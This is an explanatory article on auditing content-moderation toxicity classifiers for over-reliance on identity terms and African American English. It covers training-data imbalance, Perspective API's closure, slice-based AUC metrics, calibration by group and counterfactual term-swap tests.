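# Auditing Content Moderation Classifiers for Reliance on Identity Terms and Dialect

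## What it means for a moderation classifier to rely on an identity term or a dialect

Content moderation means deciding which user posts a website will show, hide or remove. Large sites receive more posts than people can read, so many use software for at least the first pass. A common tool is the toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or hateful. Since about 2017, researchers have found that these models can give high scores to harmless comments because the comment names a social group, as in "I am a gay man", or because its author writes African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar. An audit of a classifier tests whether it does this, how much, and for which groups.

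### From a comment to a decision

Building a toxicity classifier starts with comments that people have labelled. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. During training, a neural network converts each comment into numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights when the score differs from the label. The network can then score comments that nobody has labelled. Nobody gives it a definition of abuse, only texts and labels, so any feature of a text that helps to predict the label can affect the score. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the best-known of these models, describes its toxicity score as how similar a comment is to comments that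 people have called toxic.

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the score above which a site flags a comment. The software in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, which adds a classifier to a publisher's comment section, rejects anything above 0.8 unless the publisher changes the setting. Researchers often use 0.5 or 0.7. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API classifier, normalised its scores against a collection that was half toxic. Reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a comment is toxic therefore overstates the chance in real collections where toxic comments are rarer. In the general test set that Dixon and colleagues held back, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If 0.8 were exactly right for an evenly split collection, the same comment would have only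 about a 30% chance of being toxic at that lower rate.

Two error rates describe a classifier's mistakes at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of abusive comments that it fails to flag. Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them abusive, and hides those flagged by a classifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. It will hide 800 abusive comments and 450 acceptable ones, and let 200 abusive ones through. More than a third of the comments it hides are acceptable, even though the false positive rate is only 5%. A higher threshold would hide fewer acceptable comments but let more abusive ones through.

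A false positive removes or delays a user's post, often without explanation. Mayworm and colleagues describe transgender and nonbinary users losing posts about trans healthcare, and Black users losing posts about racial justice and their own experiences of racism. Human moderators and user reports also contribute to removals on such platforms, so these losses cannot be attributed to a classifier. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, allows a cleaner measurement because all its examples are harmless, so every flag is a false positive. At a threshold of 0.5, one classifier flagged 7.81% of the examples and another flagged 31.16%. This fourfold gap suggests that the false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of model.

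When a classifier misses abuse, the people it targets are left to read it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false positives and false negatives tend to affect the same communities, and that reducing one can increase the other. For example, a site that lowers its classifier's sensitivity to avoid wrongly flagging speakers of a dialect also protects those speakers less from abuse. They concede that the evidence for the overlap is mostly indirect, because studies of dialect have concentrated on false positives in English, while studies of missed abuse have concentrated on languages with little training data.

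### Toxic, offensive and hateful

Whether a flag counts as an error depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect, and datasets differ on this. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. A comment can be toxic in this sense without involving a social group. Hate speech is a narrower category because it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race. Offensiveness is a looser one. According to *A Unified Deep Learning Architecture for Abuse Detection* (2018), a Twitter dataset that Thomas Davidson and colleagues released in 2017 treats language as hate speech if it expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members, and as offensive if it uses offensive words, even if the meaning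 isn't offensive.

A model that flags all offensive tweets will flag far more than one that flags only hate speech. According to *Beyond Toxic* (2023), Davidson's raters labelled 77.4% of the tweets offensive, 5.8% hate speech and 16.8% neither. A model that flagged both offensive tweets and hate speech would flag 83% of this collection, while one that flagged only hate speech would flag about 6%. In another dataset that *Beyond Toxic* covers, raters had no strict definition and marked what they personally found toxic. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) describes a dataset that combines a general toxicity label with subtypes such as threat, insult and identity attack, and has separate tags for the groups in question.

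Even a single system can contain two definitions. Under Jigsaw's public definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to raters required only one of these conditions. Flagging a rude remark that would drive nobody away is therefore a false positive under the public definition but a correct detection under the raters' labels. Auditors have to say which definition they are using before they can count errors.

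### Identity terms, African American English and reclaimed slurs

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black", and is not itself an insult. People use these words in attacks, but also in news, prayer requests, dating profiles and complaints about discrimination. Usage varies, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) includes slurs in the term.

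African American English is a rule-governed variety with its own patterns of grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, put its speakers in the millions and stress that not all African Americans speak it and not all its speakers are African American. Three of its features show what "rule-governed" means:

- Speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "He nice", but not "am". ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide to the variety, gives "I coming over" as a sentence no AAE speaker would produce.
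- "Be" before a verb marks a habit. In APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now.
- "Ain't" can stand for "didn't", as in "I ain't know". Many kinds of American English have "ain't", but linguists think this past-tense use is particular to AAE.

The survey chapter also suggests that outsiders mistake the variety for slang because research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent boys in inner cities, though people of all ages speak it.

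Reclaimed slurs are words that have been used to attack a group and that its members now use among themselves without hostility. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, distinguish uses that express camaraderie within the group from uses that express pride in belonging to it. A reclaimed slur is spelled the same way as when it is used in an attack. A published test suite that Sabadin and colleagues reproduce pairs "We fought hard for queer rights" with "That's only natural for a queer like you", and the second is hateful only because of how the speaker uses the word. The boundary between reclaimed slurs and identity terms is not fixed, since Dixon and colleagues include "queer" in their list of ordinary identity terms.

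The missing information is often who wrote the post. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities whether they would report posts containing slurs, and whether their answer depended on the author belonging to the targeted group. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores were closer to their answers for outsiders than for insiders. The annotators disagreed widely, so even community members' judgements do not provide one correct answer for each post.

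### A disparity, a reliance and a wrong

People who say that a classifier is "biased against" a group may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a disparity exists, meaning that flag rates differ between groups, whatever the cause. For example, a classifier might flag 12% of comments that mention Muslims and 4% of comments that mention Christians. Even a perfect classifier would produce this disparity on a site where users abuse Muslims more often. Comparing false positive rates rules out that explanation because it only includes acceptable comments, but other explanations remain. Acceptable comments about Muslims might more often quote an insult in order to answer it, and the classifier might be reacting to the quotation.

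A classifier relies on a cue if changing that cue, and nothing else in the message, changes the score. If "My neighbour is Muslim" scores 0.45 and "My neighbour is Christian" scores 0.10, the change of word caused the difference. Reliance can exist without any visible disparity in decisions. On a site with a removal threshold of 0.8, both sentences would stay up, and a count of removals would show no disparity. If the site lowered the threshold to 0.4, it would remove the first sentence and keep the second.

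Whether a classifier's reliance on a cue is an error depends on what the classifier is for. It is an error when the cue changes the score without bearing on whether the message is abusive under the definition in use. Dixon and colleagues observe that every such model is supposed to score some texts higher than others, and a classifier that ignored a slur aimed at a reader would be useless. Identity terms can also be relevant. Under most definitions of hate speech, "I hate all Muslims" qualifies and "I hate all Mondays" does not, so a hate speech classifier should score them differently. No definition gives a reason to score the two sentences about the neighbour differently.

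The harm from this error depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues consider a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people can no longer discuss gay topics there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may be published first, while other comments are delayed.

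### How a word becomes a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the toxic label in the training data but does not make a message abusive. A classifier learns to use the cue because the correlation is real.

In an invented training set of 10,000 comments, 200 contain the word "gay". Raters labelled 120 of those 200 (60%) and 980 of the other 9,800 (10%) as toxic. A model that accepted every comment would make 1,100 errors. A model that flagged only the comments containing "gay" would make 1,060, missing 980 toxic comments and flagging 80 harmless ones. Relying on the word therefore prevents 40 errors, but it raises the false positive rate for comments containing "gay" from zero to 100%.

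Real classifiers weigh the word "gay" together with the rest of the comment. In this training set, the odds that a comment is toxic are 120 to 80 with the word and 980 to 8,820 without it, an odds ratio of 13.5. A simple model that treats each word as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 13.5 whenever "gay" appeared. A comment whose other words justified a score of 0.3 would then score 0.85, above the default threshold in Coral's plugin. A more capable model could attribute part of the effect to the insults next to the word in the 120 toxic comments, which would usually reduce the word's own contribution. To learn this, however, the model needs enough harmless comments that contain the word, and this training set has only 80.

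The invented proportions are close to those in an actual dataset. Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in their Wikipedia data and in 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 9% of the others. Their network could in principle take context into account, but the data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that training did little to discourage it from treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

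The usual test, accuracy on held-back comments from the same source, will not expose the problem, because those comments contain the same imbalance and a model that uses the shortcut will still score well on them. Some of the imbalance reflects how people on a site use a word, and some comes from how researchers gather data. Abuse makes up at most about 3% of tweets, as Garg and colleagues note, so dataset builders often search for posts with known hateful words or on heated topics. Their samples may therefore miss the harmless uses that would have balanced them.

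### Why a dialect is harder to audit than a word

An auditor can replace "gay" with "straight" and leave the rest of a message unchanged, but no single substitution works for AAE because its differences from white-aligned English run through the whole message. Blodgett and colleagues built a statistical model of dialect from 59.2 million tweets and census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. Auditors have since used it widely to compare AAE with white-aligned English, which the model identifies from words common in mostly white areas of the United States. The differences found with the model include both vocabulary and grammar. Of the words most strongly associated with Black neighbourhoods, 79.1% were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58.2% of the words most strongly associated with white ones. Some of the missing words are phonetic spellings, such as "iont" for "I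 don't" and "sumn" for "something". Constructions like "I be tripping" were about twelve times as frequent in the AAE collection as in the white-aligned one, and constructions like "I done laughed" were about nine times as frequent.

If an auditor changes one of these features, the others remain. Changing all of them produces a different sentence, possibly with a different tone or meaning. For example, "Sue is singing" loses the habitual meaning of "Sue be singing". White Southerners also leave out "are", and many American dialects have double negatives like "I ain't never had no money", so a classifier that penalised these features would also affect writers who aren't Black. Some of the distinctive spellings in the Twitter data are disguised swear words. When a post containing one scores high, the auditor has to work out whether the profanity or the dialect is responsible.

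Dialect is also a trait of the writer, whereas an identity term usually describes the person the comment is about. A classifier that penalises a dialect can therefore penalise its speakers whatever they write about. An auditor can search comments for a word like "Muslim", but generally can't tell from the text who wrote it. Blodgett and colleagues call their neighbourhood figures only a rough proxy for an author's likely demographics.

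Other software can add to the gap. When Blodgett and colleagues ran a popular language-identification program on their collections, it classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones, though nearly all of those tweets were in English. A moderation system that sorts posts by language before scoring them could treat the two groups differently even if its toxicity classifier did not.

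### Perspective API, its closure and what follows it

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation and offered for free. A website or researcher sends it a text in any of 18 languages and receives scores for toxicity and for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

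Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Two newer kinds of system do similar work. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models trained to label prompts, outputs or posts as safe or unsafe, and they take a written policy as part of their input. Other systems instruct a general-purpose language model to classify the content. Hartmann and colleagues note that with guard models, the choice of definition passes to whoever writes the prompt, and the same is true of general-purpose models. An auditor who finds that either kind of system relies on some word then has to check whether the reliance comes from the training or from the policy text.

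The question still applies to newer models. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. This shows a general weakness in telling such messages apart, but it does not establish that the systems rely on any particular identity term.

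Hartmann and colleagues, who first posted their paper in April 2026, describe what research loses with the closure. They found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for comparing other systems, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter language models' training data and 61 to evaluate language models' output; the remaining 18 were critiques. They worry most about using the service for both filtering and evaluation. If it overrates the toxicity of AAE, filtering with it removes AAE from a model's training text, and a later evaluation with the same service cannot detect the gap.

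Many of the published scores were already impossible to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without giving it version numbers or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, resubmitted about 100,000 benchmark prompts that others had scored before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 of them scored above 0.5, down from 21,744. Rescoring the output of 37 language models on a public leaderboard also changed their ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. An audit of Perspective API therefore describes the model of a particular month, though until now a researcher could at least repeat the test on the current version.

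The causes of the disparities will be even harder to determine. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were or how they worked, and Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities "measurable but not explicable". Outsiders can show that Perspective API gives AAE toxicity scores that are too high, but they cannot tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments caused this. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines. They also caution that Perspective API attracted so much criticism partly because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own classifiers, so its many known faults do not make it the worst of its kind.

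To preserve some of its output, they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can still use this archive to compare groups of comments. But testing for reliance usually means writing a new version of a sentence and scoring it. After 31 December, researchers will be able to compare two versions only if an archived dataset happens to contain both.

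## Comparing error rates across comments that mention different groups

The simplest audit compares a classifier's mistakes across slices, which are subsets of the test data defined by a feature, such as all comments that mention Jews. The auditor sorts human-labelled comments by the group they mention and counts the false positives and false negatives in each slice. The method works on archived scores and tests the classifier on real comments.

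### Identity terms in the training data

After early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences about gay people, Dixon and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. "Gay" had the largest imbalance among the terms they published, but others came close. "Queer" appeared in 0.3% of toxic comments and 0.06% of all comments, and "homosexual" in 0.8% and 0.2%. The gap was smaller for "Muslim" (0.2% and 0.1%) and very small for "black" (0.7% and 0.6%). "Feminist" was equally common in both.

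The calculation that gave a toxic share of about 58% for comments containing "gay" gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black". The estimate is unreliable for rare terms such as "bisexual", which appeared in 0.01% of toxic comments, or about one comment in a collection of this size.

Comment length complicates the comparison. Toxic comments tended to be shorter, so a term that people use mainly in short comments would appear more often in toxic ones even if it had no other connection to toxicity. Dixon and colleagues therefore also compared comments of similar length.

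### Pinned AUC and its flaw

An imbalance in the data is a reason to suspect the classifier, but an auditor needs its scores to tell whether it makes more mistakes on comments that mention some groups. One of Dixon and colleagues' measures adds up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. Calculating these rates requires a score threshold, and a gap that is large at 0.5 may disappear at 0.8. Many sites set no threshold and instead use the scores to sort comments for review.

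The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1.0 means every toxic comment scores above every acceptable one, and random scores would give 0.5.

A classifier can have a high AUC for each group separately even if it scores comments about one group too high. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave much higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not, than to comments containing "tall" or "average". The AUC was 0.93 for each word, because among comments containing the same word, the toxic ones still usually scored higher. When they pooled the comments, the AUC fell to 0.79, because many acceptable comments about short people scored higher than toxic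 comments about tall or average people. However, the pooled AUC doesn't show which word is responsible.

Pinned AUC was proposed to solve this problem. For each group, the auditor builds a test set by drawing half the comments from that group and half from the whole collection, then calculates the AUC on the combined set. In the simulation, the pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two words.

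The same team soon found that pinned AUC was unreliable. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that it is a weighted average of four AUCs. The toxic comment in a pair can come from the comments about the group or from the general sample, and so can the acceptable one. Each of the four combinations is weighted by its number of pairs. If both halves of the test set are 50% toxic, each combination has a weight of 25%. Inflated scores for the group show up when an acceptable comment about the group is paired with a toxic comment from the general sample. When most of the comments about the group are toxic, there are few such pairs, so inflated scores have less effect on the average.

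To demonstrate this, they took an early Perspective API model and a set of artificial sentences in which half the sentences for each identity term were toxic. They deleted a random half of the acceptable sentences containing "gay", which left about two-thirds of the "gay" sentences toxic. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 repetitions, although the classifier had not changed. The deletion had cut the weight of the pairs that reveal the bias from 25% to about 17%. In real datasets, the measure would therefore tend to understate the problem for the groups that attract the most abuse.

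### Three AUCs for each group

The solution was to report the parts separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, call comments that do not mention the group the "background" and define three measures:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and acceptable comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares acceptable comments about the group with toxic comments that do not mention it. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
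- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments about the group with acceptable comments that do not mention it. A low value warns of missed abuse.

Because each measure takes its toxic comments from one source and its acceptable comments from one source, changing the proportion of toxic comments in a group does not systematically shift it. A small invented example shows how the measures can disagree:

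| Comments | Scores |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, about the group | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Toxic, about the group | 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 |
| Toxic, elsewhere | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |

Every toxic comment about the group scores above every acceptable one, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. For the BPSN AUC, the acceptable comment at 0.3 scores below all three toxic comments that don't mention the group. The acceptable comments at 0.6 and 0.7 each score below two of those toxic comments but above the one at 0.5. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

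A threshold of 0.72 would perfectly separate toxic from acceptable comments about the group, but it would miss the toxic comment that scored 0.5 and does not mention the group. To catch that comment, the site would have to lower its threshold to about 0.5, which would also flag two of the three acceptable comments about the group. A classifier can therefore rank comments about a group perfectly and still penalise that group when one threshold applies to all comments.

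The BPSN AUC also depends on the scores of toxic comments that don't mention the group, so it can't replace the false positive rate. If the toxic comment that scored 0.5 had scored 0.8, the BPSN AUC would be 1.0, but the site would still flag two of the three acceptable comments at a threshold of 0.5.

Borkan and colleagues added a measure, the average equality gap, for score shifts too small to rank acceptable comments above toxic ones. It is the probability that a toxic comment that mentions the group scores higher than a toxic comment that doesn't, minus one half. The gap for acceptable comments is calculated the same way. In the example, the group's toxic comment scores higher in 6.5 of the nine pairs, counting the tie as half, so the gap is 0.22. In one of their simulations, a moderate upward shift left all three AUCs at 0.99 or above but produced a gap of 0.42. None of the measures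 detected a simulated classifier whose scores for one group had the same average but were more spread out.

Comparing across groups is also useful outside toxicity classification. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, developed a similar measure and found disparities in predictions of reoffending, income and cardiac arrest that within-group comparisons did not reveal.

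### The Civil Comments data

Comparing error rates on real comments takes a lot of data, because most comments mention no group and most of those that do are acceptable. The largest public source is Civil Comments, named after a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and released its archive. Jigsaw had people label 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity and about 450,000 of those for the groups they mention. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) reports that about ten annotators saw each comment, though some comments had more than 100. The toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic, and researchers usually count anything above one half as toxic.

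Annotators assigned the group labels by answering questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" A slice therefore contains comments about a group whether or not they use a particular word, including comments about "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity terms would miss.

Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic. The share was 13.7% for comments that mentioned women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people and 28.4% for gay people. Because these rates differ so much, comparing accuracy across groups is misleading. A classifier that accepted every comment would be right 92% of the time overall but only about 72% of the time on comments that mentioned gay people, even though it treated every comment the same way.

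For this reason *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on unfamiliar data, divides Civil Comments into 16 slices, one for each combination of eight groups and two labels. A model with ordinary training classified 92.2% of all comments correctly, but only 56.0% of those in its worst slice. A training method that concentrates on the worst slice raised worst-slice accuracy to 70.0%.

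Duchêne and colleagues trained 16 models on Civil Comments, most of them versions of the language model BERT. Averaged across groups, the BNSP AUC was between 0.94 and 0.97 for every model. The BPSN AUC was lower wherever they reported it, and only one model exceeded 0.90, by a small margin. The models confused harmless comments about a group with abuse much more than they confused abuse of the group with harmless comments elsewhere. The results were worst for comments about black, gay, Muslim and white people. Borkan and colleagues had found errors in the same direction in two versions of Perspective API.

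White people are on that list even though they're not usually thought of as a frequent target of online abuse. Comments that mention white people are often about racism, and an argument about racism can contain harsh words without being abusive.

### Calibration and abstention

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A site that uses the score as a probability also needs it to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the comments scored 0.8 are toxic. A classifier can be well calibrated overall but not for one group, because the group's comments are too few to affect the total.

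In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) used 200,000 Civil Comments, training DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of them and testing it on 20,000, of which 18,217 mentioned no group. To measure calibration, Surana sorted comments into 15 bins by score. The error in each bin is the absolute difference between the average score and the share of comments that were toxic. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of comments in each bin.

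With ordinary training, the model had an AUC of 0.940 and a calibration error of only 0.013 overall. On comments that mentioned no group, the calibration error was 0.010. The slices looked much worse:

| Group mentioned | Comments | BPSN AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 566 | 0.880 | 0.039 |
| Men | 506 | 0.865 | 0.043 |
| Christians | 474 | 0.912 | 0.042 |
| White people | 276 | 0.780 | 0.087 |
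| Muslims | 247 | 0.823 | 0.071 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.764 | 0.095 |
| Gay people | 129 | 0.801 | 0.096 |
| Jews | 83 | 0.850 | 0.144 |

The BPSN figures point to a real problem, but the calibration figures in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Surana interprets them as a hidden unfairness, with the model overconfident about every group. However, the measure counts every distance as positive, so chance differences between bins add up instead of cancelling out. Spreading 83 comments over 15 bins leaves only a few in most bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a sizeable error. In the table, calibration error rises almost exactly as the slices get smaller, as it would by chance. Surana's confidence intervals exclude zero for every group, but they come from resampling the same small slices, which does not remove this effect. Comparing each slice with equally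 small samples of other comments that had similar scores would show how much of the difference is real.

Comparisons between training methods are more convincing, because the slices stay the same. Surana also trained a version that gave extra weight to comments from small groups. For comments about white people, this raised the BPSN AUC from 0.780 to 0.884. But the calibration error, measured relative to the error on comments that mentioned no group, tripled from 0.077 to 0.232. The BNSP AUC also fell from 0.948 to 0.830, which means the model became worse at distinguishing abuse of white people from harmless comments that didn't mention them. Another method, Group DRO, repeatedly increased the weight of whichever group the model was doing worst on. It made calibration about equal across groups, but mostly by making it bad for all of them, with an error of 0.118 on comments that mentioned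 no group.

Sites often handle doubtful cases by abstention, where the classifier handles only comments that score close to 0 or 1 and human moderators review the rest. With ordinary training, the model's overall error rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 5.35%. It fell to 0.75% when the model classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, but the improvement varied by group. Without abstention, the error rate for comments about women was 3.6 percentage points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, and abstention reduced this gap to 0.1 points. For comments about white people, the gap fell from 19.9 points to 11.4. These error rates combine false positives and missed abuse, so they don't show how many acceptable comments a site would have removed.

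Abstention fails for comments about white people because the model makes many of its mistakes with high confidence. "His skin is white like the Clintons" scored 0.91, although annotators had labelled it acceptable. Human moderators would never see it if they only reviewed scores in the middle. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as moderators took over more of the model's least confident decisions.

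Setting a separate threshold for each group would work in the invented example above, but in Surana's test it narrowed the gap for comments about white people only from 19.9 points to 19.7 and widened the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana's explanation is that most acceptable comments already score near zero while a few score as high as real abuse, so no threshold separates those few from the abuse.

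These results all come from one small model and one kind of comment. When Surana applied the ordinarily trained model to a dataset of social media posts, its AUC dropped to 0.564, barely better than chance. Some research now aims specifically at calibration for many groups at once. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), for example, uses eight groups from Civil Comments as one of its test cases.

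### Labels, difficulty and cause

Every error rate depends on the assumption that the labels are right. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant assumption, and they tried to make the labels more reliable by having many people rate each comment. More raters reduce random disagreement, but they don't help if most raters share a prejudice. If raters tend to call harmless comments about gay people toxic, a classifier that copies them will agree with the labels and appear to make few mistakes. The raters also could not see the comment that a reply was answering, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry for Civil Comments.

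Surana's list of false positives includes a comment about "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", which scored 0.88 and which Surana classes as anti-racist speech. If toxicity is defined to include any rude or disrespectful comment, "scum" might justify the score, and the mistake would be in the label.

Even with perfect labels, one group's comments may be harder to classify. Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.6, and both are exactly right for every group, so 10% of comments scored 0.1 and 60% of those scored 0.6 are toxic. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 comments about group A score 0.6, compared with 500 of 1,000 about group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the site flags 40 of the 850 acceptable comments about group A (4.7%) and 200 of the 650 about group B (31%). The false positive rate is more than six times as high for group B because more of the comments about it are borderline,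 which can happen even if the classifier ignores the group's name.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this problem is general. When groups' data differ, even the best possible model will usually perform differently across them, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. They demonstrate this mathematically and with simulations and US census data, but do not test toxicity classifiers. They recommend that auditors also compare groups after weighting the data to match on content, label or score. Matching on score amounts to checking calibration by group, and in the example above it would correctly show no difference between A and B.

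But a classifier can pass that check while relying on identity alone. In Civil Comments, a classifier would be perfectly calibrated for both groups if it scored every comment about gay people 0.284, the average for those comments, and every other comment at the average for the rest, ignoring everything else in the text. Pfohl and colleagues warn that very poor models can pass this kind of test. They add that auditors cannot detect biased labels or an unrepresentative collection from the data without making assumptions about how the bias arose.

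Slices also cannot show which part of a comment caused a high score. "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" scored 0.68 in Surana's test, although annotators had labelled it acceptable. The high score may have come from "white", "black", "shoot", or the combination. The sentence is a false positive in any case, but it is evidence of reliance on an identity term only if replacing just that term lowers the score.

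## Changing the identity term and keeping the rest of the sentence

A counterfactual test changes the identity term in a sentence and keeps the rest. The auditor then compares the classifier's scores for the two sentences, which are called a counterfactual pair. The test assumes that the classifier always gives the same text the same score. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the model, so the test also works on commercial moderation services, but it is harder to apply to a dialect.

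### Measuring the change in score

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the test into a number, the counterfactual token fairness gap. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a list of identity terms and a set of sentences that contain them.
2. In each sentence, replace the term with every other term on the list, one at a time.
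3. Score the original and each altered version, and take the absolute difference between the two scores.
4. Average the differences for each sentence, then average the results over all sentences.

If f(x) is the score of sentence x, and Φ(x) is the set of its altered versions, the gap for one sentence is:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over every x′ in Φ(x)

Their ordinary classifier, a neural network trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, gave the scores below. The gaps in the last column are calculated as if these five terms were the whole list.

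| Sentence | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.780 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.390 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.345 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.405 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.420 |

For "Some people are gay", the differences from the other four scores are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so its gap is their average, 0.78. The average gap over all five sentences is 0.468. The gap measures how much the choice of term matters, but it doesn't show which term is responsible. "Some people are straight" has a score close to zero, yet its gap is larger than that of "Some people are Muslim" because its score is further from the score for "gay".

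These sentences are extreme examples. On acceptable comments from another internet forum, the same classifier had an average gap of 0.140 across 35 identity terms. Garg and colleagues used only comments of ten tokens (roughly, words) or fewer, because swapping the term in a longer comment is more likely to produce nonsense.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied a similar test to people's names. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online collections, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. They defined four measures:

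- Score sensitivity is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all sentences, where xₙ is sentence x with the name n in it. It keeps the sign, so it shows whether a name raises or lowers scores.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a sentence's scores across all the names, averaged over sentences.
- Score range is a sentence's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over sentences.
- Label distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the set of sentences flagged before the swap and B is the set flagged after it, averaged over names.

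"Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases" gives an example in which a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. The four scores have a range of 0.21 and a standard deviation of about 0.08.

Over the full collections, the average range was between 0.10 and 0.12. Some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Even with shifts this small, the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. If a site flagged 18 comments before a swap and 18 after it, and 16 were flagged both times, the label distance would be 1 − 16/20, or 0.2. Many comments evidently score close enough to the threshold for a small shift to change the decision.

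Averaging can also hide a term's effects, because a term that adds 0.2 to the scores of half the sentences and subtracts 0.2 from the other half has a score sensitivity of zero. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that swaps changed the score less when the original sentence scored high, with a correlation of −0.48. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) therefore keeps each sentence's results separate. It uses 33 sentences that range in toxicity, replaces "person" with each term under test, and groups the terms that change the scores in similar ways. This distinguishes a term that makes friendly sentences look toxic from one that makes insults look milder.

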